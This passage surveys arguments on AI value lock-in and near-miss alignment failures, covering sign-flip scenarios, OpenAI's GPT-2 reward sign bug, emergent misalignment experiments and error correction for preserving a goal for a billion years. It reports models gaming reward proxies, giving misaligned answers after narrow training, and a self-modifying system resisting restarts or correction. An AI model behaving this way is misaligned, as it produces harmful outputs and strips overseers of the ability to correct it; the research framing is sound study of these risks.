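Tomasik's second reply is more damaging because it casts doubt even on the expected share. Christiano's model depends on property rights and markets working for a very long time, and almost every political institution that once seemed robust has eventually collapsed. Another reader, Ben Kuhn, asked about wars that destroy some people's capital and spare others'. Christiano answered that a disaster that wiped out half of all capitalists at random wouldn't change what each could expect to own. Tomasik objects that wars aren't random. People with similar values tend to live near one another and suffer the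 same losses, and Germany's losses in the Second World War were partly a result of the Nazi regime's values.

Coalitions aren't random either. Weaker states may join forces against a power that looks likely to dominate, in which case its size makes it more likely to shrink. Or they may join it, which makes it grow. Christiano concedes that his model would fail, with or without machine intelligence, if everyone else tried to stamp out a value that 10% of people held. A collapse of the legal order wouldn't necessarily stop AI progress. Tomasik notes that France controlled much of Europe after its revolution and that Russia's revolution produced a superpower. Military work on AGI might even speed up during such upheaval.

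Tomasik seems right that actual shares would change a lot, but he still agrees with Christiano that if the competing values stay fixed, the best advance guess is that each value's future control will be roughly proportional to its present share. He worries more that the values might mutate. If new values replace most of today's within a thousand years, having more power now won't much affect who has power later. The debate about capital therefore depends on whether an individual agent can keep its goal as it learns and modifies itself.

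### When competition decides the future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did. Farmers became more numerous and usually won fights over land, so hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or start farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, and most people would probably not have chosen the change.

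Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from deciding the outcome:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread.
- Separate powers could coordinate strongly enough to enforce such limits among themselves.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that each group can ignore its competitors.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future if there is no world government, no strong coordination and no strong defensive advantage. Someone who thinks it would be impossible can calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future by multiplying three numbers: the chance of no world government, the chance of no strong coordination given that, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage given both. With invented values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 21%. It falls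 below 1% if they are very confident that one of the conditions will hold (cutting the last number to 2% gives 0.84%) or fairly confident about each (21% for all three numbers gives 0.93%). Assadi wants to show that dismissing an evolutionary future requires quite confident beliefs about what will happen. He would reduce the result to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct, or that uncontrolled AI systems seize power, before competition has run its course.

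He gives real examples of coordination and of defensive advantage. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one place each day, and they policed this themselves. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. But he notes that no single state has ever ruled the whole world.

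AI systems might coordinate better than people if they could show each other their code. But Assadi doubts that the code would be easy to read, since a neural network might understand its own workings no better than we understand our brains. He also questions whether rivals could trust treaty-enforcing machines they had built together. He cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for imagined nuclear disarmament inspections. The software had to look honest to expert readers but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon.

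Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect values to become more stable at technological maturity, when there is nothing major left to invent. Assadi partly disagrees. He thinks rapid invention may protect uncompetitive practices today, because the conditions for success change before selection has time to remove them. Once invention slows, selection can have that time. The two views are compatible, since a way of life that had won the competition could then last indefinitely. But a goal someone had chosen would survive only if it was competitive or if its holder no longer had to compete.

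### If one system already dominates

Much of the sceptical case depends on rivals existing. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that only a singleton could prevent a race in which ever more competitive agents replace everyone else. If goal A's holders control everything and can stop anyone from starting a competitor, B never gets the 1% from which it overtakes them. Random gains and losses among investors also stop mattering when one owner has the whole market, and coalitions have nobody left to recruit. The historical argument loses its evidence from conquest and imitation.

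Hanson disagrees with MacAskill largely about how likely dominance is. He doubts that one AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, which he considers the only proposed scenario that might lead to a takeover. But he guesses that values would converge much faster if central powers could regulate competition, and he sees such powers as dangerous for that reason.

In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) thinks it is unclear whether competition or a unified governing structure will determine the future. Competition keeps appearing in nature and society, but cooperation often grows too, as when single cells formed larger organisms. The same example shows how a dominant system could still face trouble from within. It would probably contain a vast number of agents, and if its goal depended on the balance between them, competition for influence could change that goal even without an outside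 rival. Constant editing and surveillance might prevent this, as long as the agents doing the editing stayed loyal.

Dominance might also not last. Assadi mentions Hanson's worry that a world government without competitors would gradually work less well, as ageing firms and software do. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life. Hanson adds that any power dominating Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

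## The case that a slightly wrong goal is the one to fear

How much a goal's permanence matters depends on the goal. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, an AI aimed at human welfare has a reason to create huge numbers of people, or minds like theirs. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity might settle tens of millions of galaxies. If something is wrong with those lives, the AI will repeat the fault on that scale.

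Such an AI may also be more likely to create minds that can suffer. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that our descendants would tend to simulate minds like their own, so their simulations would be more likely to be sentient than a random alien civilisation's. An AI with human-derived values would probably share this tendency.

### SignFlip

Tomasik's starkest example, on Reducing Suffering, is a scenario he calls SignFlip. An AI contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function, V (assuming that humanity has a single coherent one), and its makers tell it to maximise V. Then a cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory, changing V to −V. The AI now minimises V, so it spreads through the galaxies and produces whatever people regard as worst.

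As an invented example, suppose V scores a flourishing world at 100, an empty one at 0 and one full of torture at −100. After the flip, the torture world scores 100. An AI whose goal contained nothing about human values would be unlikely to produce that world, because very few arrangements of matter fit the description. The flipped AI's goal includes that description, and the more carefully people wrote down what they dread, the better the AI can produce it. Tomasik points out that campaigning for insects would backfire in this scenario, since an AI taught to care about ants would, once flipped, torment astronomical numbers of them.

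He calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, but he gives a real case of a message that did harm because it was almost right. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email telling Podesta to change his password. The staff member who replied called the email "legitimate" and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Attackers got into Podesta's account, which either a correct reply or an unintelligible one would have prevented.

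### MisconfiguredMinds

In Tomasik's other example, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI slightly misinterprets "happy minds" and builds somewhat abnormal brains, so the creatures have something like severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind here than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't optimizing for suffering.

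A higher probability could offset the lower intensity. If the average mind in MisconfiguredMinds suffered a thousandth as much as one in SignFlip, and there were equally many of them, the two scenarios would add the same amount to expected suffering if the first were a thousand times as likely. That ratio isn't hard to imagine, since a new kind of brain can go wrong in many ways. Sotala and Gloor mention the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. It holds that when success needs many things to go right, one mismatch may be enough for failure.

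The total also depends on which creatures the AI makes. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so Tomasik roughly estimates that an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who gives a cow more than 1/28 of a human's moral weight should therefore think that a botched attempt at happy cows would be worse than one at happy humans.

### A distorted proxy

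An AI might also care about welfare while giving too much weight to something else. Sotala and Gloor borrow Bostrom's term "flawed realization" for a goal that gets human values mostly right but contains a flaw that drastically changes the outcome. Their example is Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought avoiding the "improper" dreams it might cause was more important than avoiding the pain. An AI that learned its values from human records could pick up a priority like this and apply it everywhere.

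Suppose that an AI has noticed how much people admire those who overcome hardship, and has learned to treat hardship overcome as good in itself. It scores each life it could create as

w + kp,

where w is the person's welfare, from −10 to 10, p is the hardship they overcome, from 0 to 10, and k is the weight on hardship. An easy life might have w = 8 and p = 1, and a hard one w = −2 and p = 8. With k = 1, the easy life wins by 9 to 6. With k = 2, the hard life wins by 14 to 10. The switch comes at a k of about 1.4, so a small error in the weight can turn a mostly happy population into a mostly miserable one.

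The AI's concern for welfare still does some good. A life of unbroken agony, with w = −10 and p = 10, scores only 10 when k is 2, so the AI prefers the hard life. But if k rises above 4, agony scores higher than both of the other lives.

| Case | What the system aims at | Where the suffering comes from | Likely intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignFlip | The reverse of human values | It is the aim | As bad as the system can make it |
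| Distorted proxy | Welfare, plus something it overvalues | The system accepts it as a price | From mild to extreme, depending on how much weight welfare keeps |
| MisconfiguredMinds | Minds that count as happy | A side effect of flawed design | Comparable to severe mental illness |

This ranking is a rough judgement. Sotala and Gloor worry that a flawed learning process could pick up the human tendency to celebrate cruelty, or glorify suffering outright. Such a proxy would be close to SignFlip.

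### Mistakes made before the goal is stored

Error correction works well against cosmic rays. If one flips the sign in one of a thousand copies of V, a majority vote among the copies can correct it. But if a programmer leaves out a minus sign before anyone makes the copies, all thousand will be −V. If a stray particle later turns one of them into V, the system will change it back to −V.

For this reason, Tomasik finds human sign errors slightly more worrying than cosmic rays. He suggests running sanity checks and having independent teams each specify the utility function. These measures can catch an early mistake because they compare the record with something outside it. If each of two teams independently gets the sign wrong one time in a thousand, both will get it wrong only one time in a million.

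The same precautions would do less against MisconfiguredMinds. Two teams that rely on the same mistaken theory of happiness will make the same mistake, a common-cause failure. Testing is also harder. A flipped sign would probably show up in the first trial, but it may be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar kind of brain is depressed. Subtle errors are therefore the most likely to survive until a goal is locked in, though they probably cause less intense suffering than a flipped sign.

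### Whether the system would correct itself

Whether an AI will fix a mistake depends on whether the mistake is in its beliefs or in its goal. Suppose an AI wants minds to be happy but has a false belief about how brains produce happiness. It will count every miserable mind as a failure and change the design when it finds out. Suppose instead that its goal defines happiness as a certain pattern of brain activity. It will then count any mind with that pattern as happy, however the mind feels, and learning more neuroscience will only help it produce the pattern more efficiently. Tomasik's description of MisconfiguredMinds is consistent with both cases, but only in the second would the near miss last.

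Developers could also give an AI the goal of doing what they meant. It would then have a reason to correct a missing minus sign, provided it was right about whose intentions count and how to work them out. A mistake about either could become permanent in the same way.

If an AI's goal is wrong, greater intelligence would not be enough to correct it. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik compares such an AI to the many brilliant people who eat meat while knowing that it causes suffering. The comparison is imperfect, since some people do give up meat when they learn how farms treat animals, but that knowledge changes their behavior because they already have some empathy. Tomasik thinks basic human instincts would prevent the worst kinds of value drift in future generations, and that an AI that had failed to learn common sense about human wishes would lack this protection.

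An AI's self-correction could even remove a safeguard. *Hyperexistential separation*, a proposal that Sotala and Gloor credit to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers adding a decoy to an AI's goal. The goal would rank the existence of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it as the worst possible event, worse than any torture. If the goal's sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But an AI working as intended would realise that such a paper is likely to exist only because its goal mentions it, so it would delete the decoy when designing its successor.

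### The sign error in OpenAI's GPT-2 work

A reversed sign did once turn a language model against its makers' aims. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 to continue texts in a style people liked. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations, and a second model learned from their choices to predict a reward, r. Further training then pushed GPT-2 to maximise

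R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here x is the opening text, y is the continuation, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β is a constant. The second term, the KL penalty, limits how far the model moves from the original. Without it, a model trained to maximize reward tends to produce incoherent text.

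OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model learned to produce text with negative sentiment that was still natural language. The post doesn't explain how the two flips combined, but the effect was as if only the reward had been reversed. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeler stop training, could have prevented it.

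OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output". In the forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant asks whether the incident means that the same thing has a non-negligible chance of happening with an AGI. Another replies that GPT-2's output was nowhere near maximally bad, and that people thinking about AGI have already proposed measures to stop a one-bit change from having any effect. The harm was indeed minor, but protection against a changed bit would not have prevented it, since the computer correctly ran code that a person had got wrong. The incident is also a small example of the mechanism behind SignFlip, because the model learned what to write from the labelers' careful ratings of what to avoid. Unlike the victims of a locked-in goal, the researchers could discard the model.

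The same project produced a milder failure that looks more like the distorted proxy. For summaries, labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they could work fastest by choosing whatever copied the original. The trained model learned to copy, which the researchers didn't want. In its summaries of news articles, only 2.5% of sentences were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. But the model also became more accurate, which they did want. They judged 29 of 30 of its summaries accurate, against 6 of 30 from the untrained model.

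OpenAI had already warned in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that a simple proxy, or a complex goal that is "a bit wrong", could lead to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a video-game agent that outscored human players by about 20% on average through behaviour its designers hadn't wanted.

### Narrow training with broad effects

More recent experiments show that a small amount of bad training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected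 questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course.

The control suggests that the model infers from its training what kind of author to imitate. Someone who slips flaws into code without saying so is probably untrustworthy in other ways, while someone teaching a security course probably isn't. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* contrasts this explanation with another, in which the broad change is a by-product of training because some internal features that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

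Which explanation is right matters for near misses. If training works as evidence about an author, an honest mistake in teaching kindness might do little further damage, because it doesn't suggest a malicious author. If the broad change is a by-product, good intentions offer less protection.

The paper also traces the misalignment to a "persona subspace", a set of patterns in the model's internal activity that existed before the harmful training. Keeping the core of these patterns out of the model's activity during training prevented the broad misalignment, and adding that core to a model without the harmful training produced it. This gives some support to the worry behind SignFlip, that a system which has learned a lot about human values may need only a small change to behave badly. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment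 as broad but uneven across questions, so it isn't a complete reversal. They could partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity before the narrow training.

A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which values have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces EMERGE, a test that compares models before and after training on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate can show substantially different mixes of the eight. For a near miss, the mix matters more than the rate, because two equally frequent errors may have very different consequences for suffering.

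Evidence also suggests that such a model retains some of what it has stopped acting on. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misaligned rate from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers had found a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponds to honesty. Pushing the retrained model's activity in that direction cut the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method, and made the model more honest than the original. So outsiders could partly repair the damage with a feature that the model still had but wasn't using to repair itself.

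These experiments bear on near misses only indirectly. The trainers used harmful examples on purpose, whereas a near miss begins with an attempt to do good. The models still answered most questions acceptably, and a bad answer in a chat is very different from a lasting plan to fill space with unhappy minds. Still, the findings make it harder to assume that a small mistake in training will have only a small effect on behaviour.

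### Near-miss risk and alignment effort

There would be practically no risk of an AI narrowly missing human values if nobody tried to give it those values, and none if the attempt succeeded perfectly. Tomasik concludes that near-miss risk must rise and then fall as alignment research progresses. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100%.

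A toy model shows how late the peak could come. Suppose human values have ten parts, an AI gets each part right independently with probability q, and a near miss means getting exactly nine right. The chance of complete success is q^10, and the chance of a near miss is 10q^9(1 − q).

| Chance of getting each part right | Complete success | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 70% | 3% | 12% |
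| 90% | 35% | 39% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

On these assumptions, near-miss risk keeps growing until researchers are good enough to succeed completely about a third of the time. The real peak could be anywhere, and Tomasik doesn't claim to know which side of it we are on. In the 2021 discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, the participant MichaelStJules objects to picking a point between success and failure at which safety work stops raising the risk and starts lowering it. He thinks anyone who does so needs to explain what distinguishes the two sides, perhaps by naming a specific hurdle in alignment.

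Tomasik also asks when it would be harmful to give an AI any concern about suffering. Suppose that by default the future will contain one millionth (10^-6) of the maximum possible suffering. Making an AI care about suffering might, at best, remove all of that. But with probability p, the sign of that concern flips and the AI creates the maximum instead. As a fraction of the maximum, expected suffering is then 10^-6 without the concern and p with it, so the concern makes things worse if p is greater than one in a million. If success would remove only a tenth of the default suffering, the threshold falls to about one in 10 million.

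The result holds because there is already little suffering compared with how much is possible, which leaves little room for improvement and enormous room for harm. Someone who wants to maximise paperclips has much to gain and little to lose, since a sign flip would eliminate only the few paperclips that people would have made anyway.

Tomasik chose 10^-6 as an illustration, and p is just as unknown. The calculation doesn't show that people who care about suffering should keep quiet. He suspects that concern for suffering is quite beneficial, at least among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AGI. Leaving out a special concern for suffering wouldn't make the AI safe, because classical utilitarianism, which counts both happiness and suffering, has the same worst outcome as a view that counts only suffering. A goal that counted only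 happiness would avoid the torture in SignFlip, but it would give the AI a strong reason to create the huge populations that go wrong in MisconfiguredMinds.

### Near misses against wide misses

The curve leaves out suffering from other causes, and an AI that misses human values by a wide margin could cause a lot of it. A paperclip maximiser would still need science, engineering and control over its factories. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik suggests that it might experiment on sentient creatures or run vast numbers of "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that can themselves suffer. He thinks some such AIs would cause significantly more suffering than a friendly AI and others less. Sotala and Gloor add that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. If so, an indifferent AI would build it into its workers whenever that was efficient.

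Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse in general, for two reasons. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough human values to avoid the most extreme agony, such as torture, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate it if that was useful. And an AI with a distorted idea of sentience might create far fewer sentient minds than one that understood us correctly. He thinks that SignFlip and more realistic scenarios close to it might be so bad that they make near misses worse overall, even if these scenarios are very unlikely, but he has no firm opinion.

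Some invented numbers show why it is hard to know whether a wide miss or a SignFlip outcome adds more to expected suffering. Suppose a wide miss has a 30% chance of happening and would produce a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. It then contributes 0.3 millionths of the maximum to the expected total. If a SignFlip outcome would produce the maximum and has a one in a million chance, it contributes one millionth, about three times as much. If its chance is one in 100 million, it contributes only a thirtieth as much as the wide miss. Nobody has the evidence to tell whether the chance of a SignFlip outcome is one in a million or one in 100 million.

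*Hyperexistential separation* gives a reason to think an outcome worse than death is unlikely. Most simple goals would lead an AI only to kill us, and a worse outcome requires a system that picks out particular terrible states of the world. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also considers the worst suffering risks much less likely than human extinction, and argues that aligning AI with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent them. Sotala and Gloor are more optimistic about ordinary alignment research. They think small changes to a recipe for utopia could be worse than completely alien goals, but they expect an AI that shares human values to avoid causing astronomical suffering and to stop others from causing it, since most people don't want it.

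These writers largely agree that work aimed specifically at near misses would be useful. Sotala and Gloor propose a fallback goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. They warn against making "reduce suffering" the fallback goal, because rival AIs could then threaten to create suffering to get their way.

*Hyperexistential separation* recommends that early AIs do limited tasks and never contain a full description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. Human trainers could give death and everything worse than it the same label, "bad", so that reversing the sign of an AI's goal wouldn't make it aim for torture. A group that wanted to lock in its complete vision of a good future would have to store the information that this proposal leaves out.

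## Can a stored goal be kept free of errors for a billion years?

A full description of what a group wants from the future could take up a lot of storage, and a stray particle or a worn-out chip can change any bit of it. Tomasik's SignFlip scenario starts with one such change. Engineers know how to make random errors extremely rare, even over a billion years, if the copies of the data fail independently, but it is much harder to be sure that they will.

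### Voting among copies

The simplest protection is to store each bit several times and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of flipping. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip, which has a probability of about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three must flip, and the probability falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies makes an error about 30 times less likely.

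The system has to repair the data periodically by comparing the copies and resetting any that disagree with the majority. If it took only a single vote at the end of a long period, flips would accumulate until each copy, and so the majority, was as likely to be wrong as right. Each repair makes every copy correct again, so an error gets through only if most copies of a bit flip between one repair and the next.

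Error correction works because a bit has only two permitted values. If a computer stored a number as a voltage, a small change in voltage would look like a slightly different number, and these changes would add up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that almost all AI systems today run on discrete numbers, and that a digital computer can simulate an analog one to any precision. Error correction is less developed for quantum computers, but they know of no credible reason why AGI would need one.

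### Codes that need less space

Copying every bit uses more storage than necessary. Richard Hamming's 1950 code protects four data bits with three check bits. Each check bit records whether a different trio of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If any one of the seven bits flips, the set of failed checks identifies it. Storing each data bit three times would take 12 bits to give the same guarantee.

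Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem of 1948 says how far such savings can go. If each stored bit flips independently with probability p, the number of bits of data that each stored bit can reliably carry approaches

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 1% this is about 0.92, so protection takes only about 9% more space. The designer can still make the chance of an error as small as they like by encoding the data in long enough blocks. With simple repetition, by contrast, every reduction in the error rate takes more space per bit. The theorem doesn't provide a method for building the codes, but the best ones now come close to the limit.

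### Computing with unreliable parts

An AI has to use its goal as well as store it, and a code that protects stored data doesn't automatically protect a computation. Shannon's theorem assumes that the encoder and decoder work perfectly, but every part of a computer can fail. A computation also changes the data, so a code that protects two numbers may not protect their product. Peter Elias studied whether computation has a limit like Shannon's. *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations* (2011) notes that his first results were negative, although they don't rule one out.

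In 1952, John von Neumann found a method that uses more hardware and alternates steps of computation with steps of error correction, as Tan, Ho and Chuang explain in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). The designer replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit, and each gate (a component that performs one logical operation) with a set of identical gates. After each operation, another layer of gates takes majority votes among wires from the bundle and produces a new bundle with fewer errors. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) says that von Neumann mixed the wires at random before these votes.

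The gates that take the votes can fail too, which limits how unreliable the parts may be. Suppose that a fraction ½ − d of the wires in a bundle are wrong, where d is small. A perfect vote among three wires increases the margin d by a factor of 1.5. If the voting gate itself gives the wrong output with probability ε, it also shrinks the margin by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Voting therefore helps only if

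1.5 × (1 − 2ε) > 1,

which means that ε must be below one in six. Above that, repeated votes turn the bundle into random noise. Computing with a bit is harder than preserving it, and the threshold for von Neumann's own design was about 0.73%.

A part with a failure rate just below the limit would also need enormous redundancy. *Maximum Error Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computation using Maximum a posteriori (MAP) Hypothesis* (2009) cites a comparison of several methods in which devices that fail 1% of the time need about 1,000-fold redundancy. Today's chips are far more reliable than that. Parts can also tolerate a higher failure rate if they can signal an error. Tan and colleagues show that two-input gates with a third state reserved for errors can tolerate a failure rate of one in six (about 17%), compared with about 9% for ordinary two-input gates.

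The hardware needed to protect each operation grows slowly with the length of the computation. Suppose the computation has w operations and we want at most a 1% chance that any of them goes wrong. Each protected operation can then fail with a probability of at most 0.01/w. Since each extra unit of hardware cuts the failure rate by a constant factor, the hardware needed per operation grows in proportion to log(w), and the total work grows in proportion to w log w. If each unit cuts failures tenfold, 10²⁰ operations need 22 units each and 10³⁰ operations need 32, which is less than 50% more hardware per operation for ten billion times as many operations.

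Von Neumann's circuits allow wires between distant parts. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* describes a design in which each cell communicates only with its neighbours. For a computation that uses S cells for T steps, the design repeats each symbol about log²(ST) times. If ST is 10⁵⁰, running the computation a thousand times longer requires only about 12% more copies of each symbol.

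### A petabyte for a billion years

Forethought's paper links to a calculation of how much redundancy this takes in practice. Suppose one petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) is stored on hardware that somebody services and replaces when necessary. Each copy of a bit has a probability p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping each day. Once a day, the system resets all copies of each bit to the majority value. A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days.

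With only one copy, a bit flips about 5.5 times on average, so it has about a 0.4% chance of never flipping. (It might flip an even number of times and end up correct, but by then its value is essentially a coin toss.)

With three copies, an error requires two of them to flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3p². Multiplying by the number of days and bits gives

3p² × (3.65 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 million errors.

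These errors are a tiny share of the petabyte, but one could be in a minus sign. With five copies, an error requires three copies of the same bit to flip on the same day. The probability of that is about 10p³, which lowers the expected number of errors in the whole petabyte to about 0.0001.

| Copies of each bit | After a billion years | After a trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essentially random data | Essentially random data |
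| 3 | About 2 million errors | About 2 billion errors |
| 5 | 99.99% chance of no errors | About a 9% chance of some error |
| 7 | Almost certainly no errors | About a 5 in a trillion chance of some error |

The flip rate comes from an answer on a programmers' website and describes working memory, which is probably less stable than a storage drive. The conclusion can hold even if this number is far off. If the true rate were ten times higher, five copies would have about a 9% chance of some error over a billion years, and seven copies would reduce that to about 5 in 100 billion.

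The number of errors depends strongly on how often the system repairs the data. If it did so once a year instead of once a day, five copies would leave about 13 errors after a billion years, because flips would have 365 times as long to coincide. Very frequent repair also has a drawback, since the repair operations can introduce errors.

Daily votes can't recover data when a whole site is destroyed, so the calculation also assumes five sites, each holding the five-fold record. If each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, or about one loss every three years, and is restored within a day of a loss, the chance that all five fail on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵. The record then has about a 99.96% chance of surviving a billion years without losing every site at once. This takes 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of original data. Over a trillion years, five sites would have only about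 a 69% chance of success, but seven would be almost certain to succeed.

On these assumptions, storage adds about 5 in 10 trillion per year to the hazard rate, which is about 1/200 of the billion-year benchmark of 1 in 10 billion.

Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, accepts Forethought's claim about error correction and concludes that a digital entity could preserve its control without error "in perpetuity". This is too strong, because any fixed number of copies will eventually fail. With five copies and daily repair, the expected number of errors in the petabyte reaches one after about 10 trillion years.

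Formation Research also suggests ending a bad lock-in by deliberately introducing errors, such as by adding random noise to a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A system that could add copies could protect itself against random noise. If someone made bits flip a thousand times as often, a petabyte stored in five copies would acquire about 100,000 errors over a billion years, but two more copies would cut the chance of even one error to about 0.5%. Formation Research also considers building in regular restarts, but concedes that this would fail against a system able to modify its own architecture. An attacker would have to damage many copies at once to destroy a well-protected record.

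### When copies fail together

Suppose a common-cause failure has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every copy. The record's chance of surviving a billion years is then e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. Having a thousand copies instead of five makes no difference, because the same event destroys them all.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that error correction depends on errors being independent. They consider this a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger accidents. A meteor that hits a computer affects all its bits at once, and no error-correcting code inside that computer can save the data. They would therefore store copies at many distant sites, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy them all.

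In the five-site calculation, data losses at different sites must be almost completely independent. Each site loses its data about once every thousand days. If one in a million of those losses came from an event that hit all five sites, the record would almost certainly not last a billion years. At one in a billion, it would have about a 69% chance. For a 90% chance, no more than about one loss in 3.5 billion could come from such an event. Nobody could measure such a small fraction from experience, so designers would have to identify the possible shared causes and deal with each of them.

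The same problem arises within a site. Five copies of a petabyte would have about 600,000 bit flips a day. The daily vote would repair nearly all of them, but only if the copies of each bit were stored far enough apart that one fault didn't flip several of them.

### Evidence from large computing fleets

Data centres provide some evidence on whether real faults are independent. Their operators worry about silent data corruption, in which a machine produces a wrong result without signalling an error. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a Meta analysis that found this in about 1 in 1,000 machines. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta report that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours during AI training on 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing. Silent corruption caused roughly 1.4% of these failures, or about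 one every eight days. Google saw such corruption every one to two weeks in clusters of its own AI chips.

These events are rare for any one chip. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That is an average of one incident for about every 220 years a single GPU runs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure in training.

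But these errors look very different from the random flips in the petabyte example. Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected came from a persistent fault and could recur on the same GPU. A faulty chip can also corrupt several bits at once. In one case, the wrong values in a table of results appeared at regular intervals, often four in a row, and the researchers traced them to one faulty unit in the chip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes similar patterns in simulations of faults in a GPU's circuits. In over three million simulator hours, only a minority of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit. If all five copies of a bit passed through one faulty chip, they could easily fail together.

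Age could also be a shared cause of errors. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs and found that only a quarter of the faults had appeared in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared around a year after it. Once a GPU began making errors, it typically made more over time. The chip vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. If an operator bought all its chips at once and used them equally heavily, many of them might therefore deteriorate together.

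In Zheng and colleagues' experience, synthetic tests missed over 60% of defective GPUs, because a fault might appear only with particular operations and input values. Error counts from error-correcting memory did not correlate with silent corruption. Memory still seems to be better protected than computation, and Zheng and colleagues don't consider it a source of the errors they studied. However, Lei and colleagues found one case in which a single bit flipped in a GPU's memory without triggering the protection.

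They also recorded a small, real example of a sign flip. When they repeated a multiplication on a faulty GPU, the chip very rarely returned a large positive number instead of the correct result, about −8.58 × 10²⁰. Testing the chip only a few times would probably have missed the fault.

Voting across different chips can handle this sort of defect, and some companies already use it. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta compares the results of every pair of GPUs in a machine. If one GPU's results differ from all the others, the system takes the machine out of service. When Meta used the same check to screen new machines, it caught more than twice as much silent corruption as the vendor's tool.

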